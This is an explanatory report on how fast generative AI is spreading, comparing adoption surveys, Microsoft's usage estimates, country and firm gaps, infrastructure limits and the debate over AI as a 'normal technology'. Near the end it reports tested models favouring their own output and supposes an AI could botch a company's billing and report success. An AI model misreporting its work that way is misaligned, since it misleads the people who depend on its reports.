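M-Pesa also depended on the lack of an alternative. In South Africa, where far more people had bank accounts, the mobile company Vodacom launched it in 2010, relaunched it in 2014 and closed it in 2016 because too few people used it.

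## How fast is AI spreading, and who uses it?

People in nearly every country could open ChatGPT soon after its release, so countries now differ mainly in how many people use AI and how much they use it. Estimates of how many people use AI vary widely. In the second quarter of 2026, an American survey found that 62% of adults under 65 used generative AI, while Microsoft estimated that 33% of working-age Americans did. The survey relies on people's own reports, while Microsoft relies on data from their computers.

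### Surveys of Americans

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026. Over the same period, the share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), by the same economists, uses an online survey of a nationally representative sample of this age group. An earlier version of the research put total use in late 2024 at nearly 40%, so the estimates can shift by several points depending on the survey's details.

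Nearly 90% of AI users use it every week and about a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), a monitor that collects adoption surveys. That works out to about 55% of adults under 65 using AI weekly and 15% daily.

To compare AI with older technologies, Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product: IBM's personal computer in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in late 2022. About three years after those dates, about 55% of working-age adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for the PC and 30% for the internet. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already had. At work, where employers usually buy the equipment, they found that generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC.

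*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) shows that use of generative AI at work dipped at the end of 2024 and has risen every quarter since. The last three gains were 3.4, 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points. Growth may be slowing, but two smaller gains in a survey of this size are weak evidence of that.

Other surveys of workers disagree on the trend. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that 50% used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023 (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). That 50% includes people who use it only a few times a year, and 13% used it daily. A third survey, by Hartley and colleagues, found a recent fall in use at work. Stanford's monitor lists all three surveys without resolving the disagreement.

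Pew Research Center (2026) asked about chatbots in February and included older people:

| | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33% | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| 2026 | 49% | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |

In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would include someone who tried one once. In 2026 it asked whether they use chatbots, so use may have grown more than the table shows.

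### Why Microsoft counts about half as many

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI. Microsoft calculates what share of Windows users who agree to send usage data visited an AI tool. It multiplies this by the estimated share of working-age people who have a PC or tablet, then scales the result up to include phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that a single visit to any of 19 tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, counts as use. Microsoft leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity a month, but activity of any kind counts, so the rule doesn't exclude light users of AI.

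The adjustment for phones could explain much of the difference from the surveys. If d is the share of people who use AI on a computer and r is the ratio of mobile to desktop traffic in the country, Microsoft's estimate is roughly:

d + rd − (d × rd)

The last term removes people counted on both devices. If r is 1, meaning that Americans use the web equally on phones and computers, a result of 33% implies that d is about 18%, because 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.33. To get the survey's 62% from the same d, AI users would have to be three times as common on phones as on computers.

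Microsoft's estimate of AI use may be too low. Microsoft assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as web traffic in general, which Misra and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check. Many people use ChatGPT through a phone app, which a measure of web traffic misses. Microsoft also can't directly observe Macs, or the AI features inside other companies' search engines and office software, which some survey respondents probably count when they say they use AI. However, Microsoft also assumes that using AI on a computer makes someone no more likely to use it on a phone. If the same people tend to do both, as seems likely, this assumption raises the estimate slightly.

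The surveys may also overstate use, because people who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than average, and some may not want to seem behind. But Pew's figures imply that about 57% of American adults under 65 use chatbots, which is much closer to 62% than to 33%.

The companies' own counts also suggest that Microsoft's figures are too low. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. Microsoft's worldwide figure for the second quarter, 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64, comes to only about 1 billion people across all 19 tools. OpenAI's count includes some people outside that age range and may count a person with two accounts twice, but it leaves out the many people who use only a rival product. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. We can't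 add OpenAI's and Google's totals because nobody has published how many people use both.

Microsoft's figures for individual countries are even less reliable. Where few Windows owners share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft blends the country's own figure with the world average. If owners in a country share data half as often as the world average, the two figures get equal weight. A country where 45% use AI would appear at about 30% if the world average were 15%. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft put Denmark at 28.7% and Italy at 27.8%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveyed people aged 16 to 74 in 2025 and found that 48% of Danes and 20% of Italians had used generative AI in the previous three months. The blending could lower Microsoft's figure for Denmark, but it can't explain why its figure for Italy is higher than Eurostat's.

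Microsoft's series is therefore better for following broad trends than for ranking similar countries. Even the trends may understate growth if people are moving from websites to phone apps.

### Rich and poor countries

Microsoft's quarterly report for early 2026, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, gives results back to the first half of 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *微软报告* ("Microsoft Report"), reported the second-quarter figures. The last two rows are calculated from the others:

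| Share of people aged 15–64 | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| North minus South, in points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

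The gap has grown in percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide, but the ratio has barely changed because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups in roughly a year. Early growth on an S-shaped curve gives little indication of its ceiling, so it is too early to tell whether the South will catch up late or level off lower.

Income explains much of the variation in AI use between countries. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and AI use, where 1 would mean identical rankings. There are large exceptions. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate of AI use in the first quarter of 2026, at 70.1%, ahead of richer countries, while the United States ranked 21st.

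AI use is similarly uneven within the United States. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports average use of 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.7% in counties around smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones. Metropolitan use is about twice rural use, a slightly larger ratio than the one between the Global North and Global South. Counties with many residents aged 18 to 24 averaged 28.6%, compared with 20.3% elsewhere, which Microsoft links to colleges.

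The gaps between countries look much wider when heavy use counts for more than light use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. In the September 2025 edition of its *Anthropic Economic Index*, Singapore had about 4.6 times the use expected for its working-age population and India about 0.27 times, a ratio of 17 to 1. Microsoft's figures for the same two countries, 58.6% and 14.2%, differ by only 4 to 1. Part of the difference arises because Claude's customers include many programmers and businesses, and part because some countries' users use AI more heavily.

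No company's figures cover the whole world. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) started with a list of 141 economies and, after dropping those with missing data, kept 114 for Anthropic, 106 for Microsoft and 88 for OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their products in China or Russia, so their data provide very little information about use there.

### When will American states even out?

Anthropic also calculates its index for American states. In the September 2025 edition, Washington, D.C., and Utah had the highest use per person, nearly four times what their populations would predict. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that states with low use were catching up, and estimated that use per person would be equal across the country in two to five years if the pace continued. In March it lengthened the estimate to five to nine years because those states were catching up more slowly.

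The first estimate compared August with November 2025, and three months is a short time to measure convergence. Chance also makes convergence look faster than it is. A small state with unusually high use in August would probably fall back towards the average by November even if its underlying use had not changed. The estimate was revised by a factor of about two within two months, which shows how uncertain such estimates are.

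Even if use of Claude became equal across states, large gaps could remain within them. Microsoft's data suggest a gap of about two to one between cities and rural counties, which state averages would not show. People in different states might also use Claude equally but for things of unequal value.

### Firms

Surveys have put the share of U.S. firms using AI as low as 10% and as high as 78% in the same year. The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers businesses of all sizes, long asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks (quoted in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, 2026). A bakery that used ChatGPT to write a job advertisement could truthfully answer no. In late 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function. The share of firms answering yes jumped from about 10% to about 18% by the end of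 the year, probably mostly because of the new wording.

A Federal Reserve staff note compared the 18% with two other surveys, according to TechInformed. The survey by Bick and colleagues found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

All three could be true. If one firm with 900 workers uses AI and nine firms with 20 workers each do not, only 10% of the firms use AI, but that one firm employs 83% of the workers. Most of those 900 workers might never use it themselves. The Fed's economists add that surveys differ in how much use is enough to count, that executives may not know what their staff do, and that some respondents may give the answer they think sounds best.

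Firm size matters as much in Europe. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was about 17% among firms with 10 to 49 employees, 30% among those with 50 to 249, and 55% among larger ones. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, reported nearly the same shares in January 2026, with 20.2% of firms overall, 17.4% of small firms and 52.0% of large ones using AI. These surveys leave out the smallest businesses, which the American census includes, so the European and American averages aren't directly comparable.

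Large firms usually have technical staff and can spread the cost of a new system over more work. Large cotton mills switched to electricity before small ones, and AT&T automated big-city exchanges first, for similar reasons. But a chatbot subscription costs a small firm far less than a new motor cost a mill, and small firms still trail large ones in adopting AI, which suggests that the subscription is a minor part of the expense.

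Executives expect little growth in the number of firms using AI. Researchers surveyed senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026 for Stanford's monitor. On net, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. American firms reported the most use and those in Mexico and South Africa the least, but respondents expected the gaps between countries to narrow. In most of the countries, firms expected to use generative AI less and other kinds, such as machine learning for processing data, more. Executives' forecasts about a technology this new deserve little weight, but these suggest that most firms that want AI already consider themselves users.

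### How much do people use it?

The survey by Bick and colleagues also measures depth. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives three of its series:

| Share of American workers or work hours | Third quarter 2024 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

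If users and non-users work equally long hours, weekly users spent 14.5% of their work hours (4.1/28.2) using AI in 2024 and 16% (6.3/39.2) in 2026. Total hours with AI rose by 54% over these two years, mostly because the number of weekly users rose by 39%. The hours each user spent with AI rose by only 11%.

The 2.2% of work time saved is an average over all workers. That is 53 minutes of a 40-hour week, and for weekly users alone the figure is a little over two hours. These are respondents' own estimates, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. Saved time also adds to output only if workers do something useful with it.

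Between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they performed and which ones AI regularly helped with. The share of workers using AI was at least 20% in more than 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of tasks. It reached 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks and did not exceed 70% for any task.

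AI use was highest for reading technical documents (61.3%) and preparing research reports (60.7%). Nobody reported using it to drive a truck or collect samples from patients. Use also differed from predictions based on what AI should be able to do. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries used it, compared with a predicted 61%. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes limit use in jobs that handle sensitive records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49.0% used it, about double the predicted rate.

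Workers in the same job, doing similar tasks, also differed greatly in how much they used AI, and age, sex and education explained little of this. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, perhaps because it takes time to learn what the tools are good for, or because enthusiasts started earlier and would have used AI more anyway. The economists lean towards the first explanation. If they are right, today's new users should use AI for more of their tasks as they gain experience.

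OpenAI has reported a similar gap among its customers. In January 2026 it described a "capability overhang", the difference between what AI systems can do and what most people get from them. A typical heavy user of ChatGPT used about seven times as much of its reasoning capacity, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, as a typical user. Among more than 70 countries with many users, some used three times as much per person as others. OpenAI sells this capacity, so it has an interest in presenting low use as a problem. Heavier use is not always better, and some people don't need long reasoning. A separate OpenAI report on businesses, from December 2025, found that workers in the top 5% sent six times as many messages as the median worker.

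Anthropic measures how narrow use is by sorting conversations into work tasks. In November 2025, ten tasks out of thousands made up 24% of conversations on Claude's website and app. By February 2026 they made up 19%, so people were using it more broadly. Much of the use is still programming, which made up over a third of conversations in the September 2025 report.

### What holds poorer countries back

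Nobody can use a chatbot without electricity, an internet connection and some skill with a computer or phone. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people, about half the world, lack at least one of these. Its first-quarter report for 2026 gives the share of people in each group of countries who reach each stage:

| | Global North | Global South | Ratio added at this stage |
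|---|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Uses the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.24 |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.06 |
| Uses generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.23 |

The last column is the North's figure divided by the South's, which shows how much each stage adds to the difference. For example, 92% of people with electricity in the North use the internet, compared with 74% in the South, a ratio of 1.24. Multiplying the four ratios gives 1.79, the North's total advantage in AI use.

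If the South had the North's rates of electricity and internet use, and nothing else changed, its AI use would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing roughly half the gap. This probably overstates the effect of connections alone. People still without them are poorer and less educated on average, and many rural Kenyans who got free electricity connections hardly used them.

Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to AI use is internet access, and that people already online in countries with low internet use want AI as much as people elsewhere. Among countries with enough data, they compared the 15 with the lowest internet use to the rest. On average, 9% of working-age people in the 15 countries used AI, compared with 17% in the others. Among internet users, however, the share was slightly higher in the 15 countries, at 23% compared with 20%. In Zambia, 12% of working-age people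 used AI, but 34% of those online did.

This method, however, overstates AI use in poor countries. To avoid very low estimates, Microsoft assumes that at least 10% of working-age people in every country have a computer. Where the true share is 3%, this more than triples the estimate. Dividing by a small number of internet users then magnifies the error. Burundi is an extreme case. It has no estimate of its own, so it takes a regional average of 6.4%. Dividing that by the small share of people who are online implies that 55% of Burundian internet users use AI, more than in France. The 15 countries in the comparison all have their own estimates, but the 10% rule applies to them too.

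The World Bank's figures also point the other way, with nearly 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Microsoft counts a person after a single visit, while the World Bank counts every visit, so both sets of figures could be right if people online in poor countries are about as likely to try AI as people elsewhere but return far less often. The difference seems too large for this to be the whole explanation, and the true gap in the share of internet users who try AI is probably somewhere between the two.

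The best AI subscriptions are priced for rich countries. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, or $240 a year, while GDP per person is $602 in Malawi and $193 in Burundi. OpenAI has sold a cheaper plan in India since 2025 for 399 rupees a month (under $5). Free versions have tighter limits and still require mobile data, which many people in the poorest countries can't easily afford.

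The Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot in January 2025, along with an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Its success shows how much a free product can matter. In China, where ChatGPT is not available, Microsoft estimates that the share of working-age people using AI rose from 8% to 20% within months, although it has only partial data there. DeepSeek's chatbot was both free and in the national language, so the effect of price in China can't be separated from that of language. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* estimates that DeepSeek's use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions.

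**Language.** Most AI training text is in English and a few other large languages, and models work worse in languages with little written material online. Microsoft says that countries where such languages dominate use AI less, even after allowing for income and internet access, and cites Malawi and Laos. Malawi is a poor example because its figure is a regional average shared with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique. Laos has its own estimate. It is richer than Nepal and has a slightly larger share of its people online, but 9% of its internet users use AI, compared with 22% in Nepal. The two countries differ in many other ways, including the use of English in Nepal's schools.

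South Korea is a better test because we can follow it over time. Its share was 25.9% in the first half of 2025. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than earlier models. The share rose to 30.7% in the second half of the year and 40.6% by the second quarter of 2026. Use in Japan also rose quickly as models improved in Japanese. On one difficult test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. But new image tools and government programmes arrived in the same period, so better language skills were probably only part of the cause. Japan's share in the second quarter was still only 24.7%, compared with 33.0% in the United States, so good language support alone does not bring a rich country level with others.

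Speakers of smaller languages may wait much longer for models that work well in their languages. The benchmark Microsoft uses to show progress beyond English covers 14 languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but not Lao or Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi. AI companies have the strongest reason to improve their models in languages with many paying customers, much as seed companies introduced hybrid corn first in the most profitable regions.

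## Does what slowed earlier technologies also slow AI?

Six things slowed earlier technologies most: the need to build a network, the price to the user, the redesign of work, a shortage of skills, unreliability and the law. The first two barely slowed AI at first, because billions of people already had a phone and the first chatbots were free, but both become obstacles again when people use AI heavily. The other four slow AI much as they slowed electric motors, and people disagree most about whether AI will become good enough to overcome them by itself.

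### Data centres and power

AI needs no new wire to the home, but its answers come from data centres, which companies can't build as fast as they would like. *Key questions on energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2026) reports that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. Its central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand, with data centres that specialise in AI more than tripling their use to 465 TWh.

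Builders face long waits for equipment and connections:

| What they are waiting for | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| A new chip factory | about 2 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| A connection to the grid | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory. The IEA expects a shortage of it to last until at least late 2027, and analysts estimate factories can make enough for at most 25 gigawatts (GW) of AI servers a year until then. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American data center projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025.

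In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting for a grid connection, most of them data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Developers will never build many of these projects, so the queue is a poor guide to future demand, but the grid operator still has to study the applications.

A farm beyond the end of the power line had no electricity, but people in Nairobi can use AI that runs in a data centre in Texas. When data centres are in short supply, AI companies raise prices or tighten usage limits, which affects customers everywhere. This slows growth in how much each person uses AI much more than growth in the number of users.

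Simple AI queries need little power. The IEA calculates that if AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. By comparison, American power stations took 30 years to cut the fuel they burned per kilowatt-hour by about three-quarters.

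But people are moving to heavier uses, such as video, long reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. Switching to a task that needs a thousand times as much energy cancels out three years of tenfold annual savings. The supply of power and chips therefore hardly limits how many people can ask a chatbot a question, but it could limit how many can keep agents working all day.

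Financing could also slow the build-out. The IEA's projection implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than the technology companies can pay from their own cash. The companies will have to borrow, so the pace depends partly on whether investors keep expecting a return.

### The price of heavy use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, as much as ten years of ChatGPT Plus costs in the United States. Over 230 working days, that would be about $550,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but most other employers pay list price or close to it, and few could spend this much on each employee.

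The price of using AI for a given task should keep falling quickly. The IEA cites industry reports that the cost of generating a given amount of text has fallen by orders of magnitude over several years. An employer who waits can therefore buy the same amount of AI use that heavy users buy today for much less, but will be behind employers who pay for the newest models.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

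Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton University, made the best-known case that AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy over decades, as those did, and that people can keep control of it.

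They argue that AI has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy, and that each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan summarised the stages in slides for a World Bank conference:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of people working with and without the product | Models can do a task but not reliably |
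| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but exam questions differ from lawyers' daily work. Work that depends on judgment, such as planning a legal argument, is harder to test because it has no single right answer.

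The stages also depend on each other, because developers improve products by seeing how people use them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could collect much of the data only on real roads, and safety limited how many cars they could put there at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to resemble driving more than chess. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

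This argument does not require AI to stop improving. A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that people should not become more sympathetic to its view when a model disappoints, or less sympathetic when one impresses. This avoids judging the theory by a bad test, but it also means that most news about AI has no bearing on it.

### Reliability and the law

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that helps institutions make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that errors in complex models are hard to find in advance. Epic, an American medical records company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.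 It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are the treatment for sepsis.

A simple calculation shows why the cost of mistakes matters so much. Suppose a task takes a person three hours. An AI model does it instead, and the person spends half an hour checking the result. The model succeeds with probability p. If the check finds a failure, the person does the task by hand. If the check misses one, which happens with a share m of failures, the mistake costs E hours of work to put right. The expected cost of using AI, in hours, is:

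0.5 + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × 3 + m × E]

Using AI is worthwhile if this comes to less than three hours. If the check misses 5% of failures, the success rate AI needs is:

| Cost of a missed mistake | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 25% |
| 100 hours | 68% |
| 1,000 hours | 95% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.5% |

A model that succeeds half the time is useful for writing a throwaway trial script, but a hospital should not use it to set drug doses. The calculated reliability thresholds assume that people make no mistakes, so the real ones are somewhat lower. As models become more reliable, they should spread first to work where mistakes do little harm and last to the most dangerous work, even without regulation.

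Regulation often reinforces this order. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. But regulation doesn't always hold back the best product. The self-driving car company Waymo was more cautious than its rival Cruise. Regulators revoked Cruise's licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor count among the main reasons Cruise fell behind.

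Some jobs have lasted longer than AI's abilities alone would suggest. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Forecasts now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because of any known advantage radiologists have over AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

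### Skills and the redesign of work

Anyone who can write a sentence can use a chatbot, so AI demands less skill from a beginner than most software. Organisations still need people who know which work to give it and how to connect it to their data. When the IEA asked energy companies in 2025 about their greatest barrier to adopting AI and digital technologies, the most common answer was a lack of digital skills, followed by limited knowledge of what to use the technologies for. Energy companies employ fewer AI specialists than many other industries, so companies in other industries may answer differently.

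A model also can't manage equipment that sends it no data. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are "smart" meters, which report their readings automatically, and for gas meters the figure is 10 to 15%. AI also needs robots to do physical work. Industrial humanoid robots cost at least $100,000 each, and installations of industrial robots have stayed roughly level despite much more investment in robotics companies.

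In interviews for the OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, organisations that help firms adopt AI said that managers struggle to see how it could help with practical problems and underestimate how much of the business they will have to change. Factory owners had the same difficulty with the electric motor, which brought its full benefits only after they had rearranged the building around it.

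### Can AI install itself?

An AI system might be able to help reorganize the company that adopts it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. It could read the company's records, write the software that connects its departments and propose a better way to divide the work. If so, reorganization, the slowest part of earlier rollouts, could speed up as AI improves.

In the AT&T example, automating both switching and billing lowered the cost per unit by 0.20. If the change cost the equivalent of 10,000 units of output, the company would have to produce 50,000 units to recover the money. If AI did most of the redesign and cut its cost to 2,000 units, the company would recover it after 10,000. A small firm producing 5,000 units a year would then wait two years instead of ten. A firm ten times as large would wait only a year even without that help, so small firms would gain most from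 AI that can install itself.

Steve Newman suggests in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required people to restructure the job. Newman adds that a few fast movers might be enough for AI to spread quickly. Start-ups, countries with few regulations, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could take business from cautious competitors.

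The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025) that AI systems as capable as people would spread through firms very quickly, because they would be easier to take on than human staff. They could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and one that had learned a skill could pass it to the others. Patel therefore thought adoption was slow because the models of the time still lacked important abilities, and he dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow adoption to the slowness of organisations.

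Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that diffusion takes time but doesn't expect it to take decades. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that start-ups would help slower companies adopt AI or, failing that, take their customers. An earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), listed limits on how much intelligence alone can speed up progress, including human laws and the time that experiments on living things take, but predicted that AI would increasingly find ways around them. Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if customers believe these predictions.

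*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, questions the comparison with electricity. It argues that earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools, whereas AI can do the thinking and act on a request in plain language. It therefore treats the slowness of institutions as evidence about institutions more than about AI. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

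The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks ordinary companies may not matter much at first. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research inside a leading company, which then develops systems far more capable than people. Hospitals and banks could still be deciding which AI systems to buy at that point. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, sees this self-improvement as central to the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

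### Narayanan and Kapoor's answers

They respond to the claim that AI is already spreading fast by arguing that millions of people can have access to a product without using it well. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors in one survey said they used AI, but for many this meant transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

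The first of these examples also supports their critics. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it made ChatGPT choose automatically when to use a reasoning model, and use of these models rose dramatically. The company had changed the product so that users didn't need to learn this skill, which AT&T could never do with a telephone exchange.

They also argue that an AI system could greatly improve its own design and still face the same outside obstacles, such as drug trials, regulators and secret data. Institutions create other bottlenecks. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. In some fields the gains may cancel out, because a lawyer who drafts twice as many documents with AI will face an opponent who does the same.

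They expect people to keep supervising AI for commercial reasons too, because someone has to specify what a company wants and a poorly controlled system would make too many expensive mistakes. But in a footnote to their guide, they admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement by building its own better successors.

The comparison with an employee has a weakness that neither side discusses much. New staff understand plain language but still need months to become useful, because they have to learn who decides what and which rules people ignore. An AI system could learn this once for a whole company and share it among thousands of copies. It could not easily take that knowledge to the next company, which would not want a competitor's secrets used or its own passed on. It also cannot consent to a reorganisation on behalf of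 a manager whose department would disappear. AI might therefore reduce the technical work of reorganising much faster than the political resistance to it.

### Evidence from places where reorganising is cheap

AI companies and AI research groups should be the easiest places for AI to spread. Their staff know the tools, much of their work is code, and most mistakes are easy to fix. If AI does little there, we can't blame slow adoption by hospitals or caution among lawyers.

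METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about one hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

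Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, which works well for code and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction. The weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise Kapoor.

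*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports Epoch AI's tests of six recent models on tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. This gap fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness.

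The models' mistakes are particularly relevant to whether AI can install itself. The models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A system with these faults could redesign a company's billing, make it worse and report success, so someone at the company would have to notice the problem.

According to OpenAI's November report, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so some of the improvement may come from better choices, and the results don't apply to the work they kept. Even so, 46%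 is well above the success rate needed in the calculation above when mistakes do little harm, and well below the rate needed when they do a lot.

The largest claimed effect is at Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from this that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, and sharply shortened its forecast timelines. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

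Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the estimate is far larger than the 2.2% of working time that American workers thought AI was saving them. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it.

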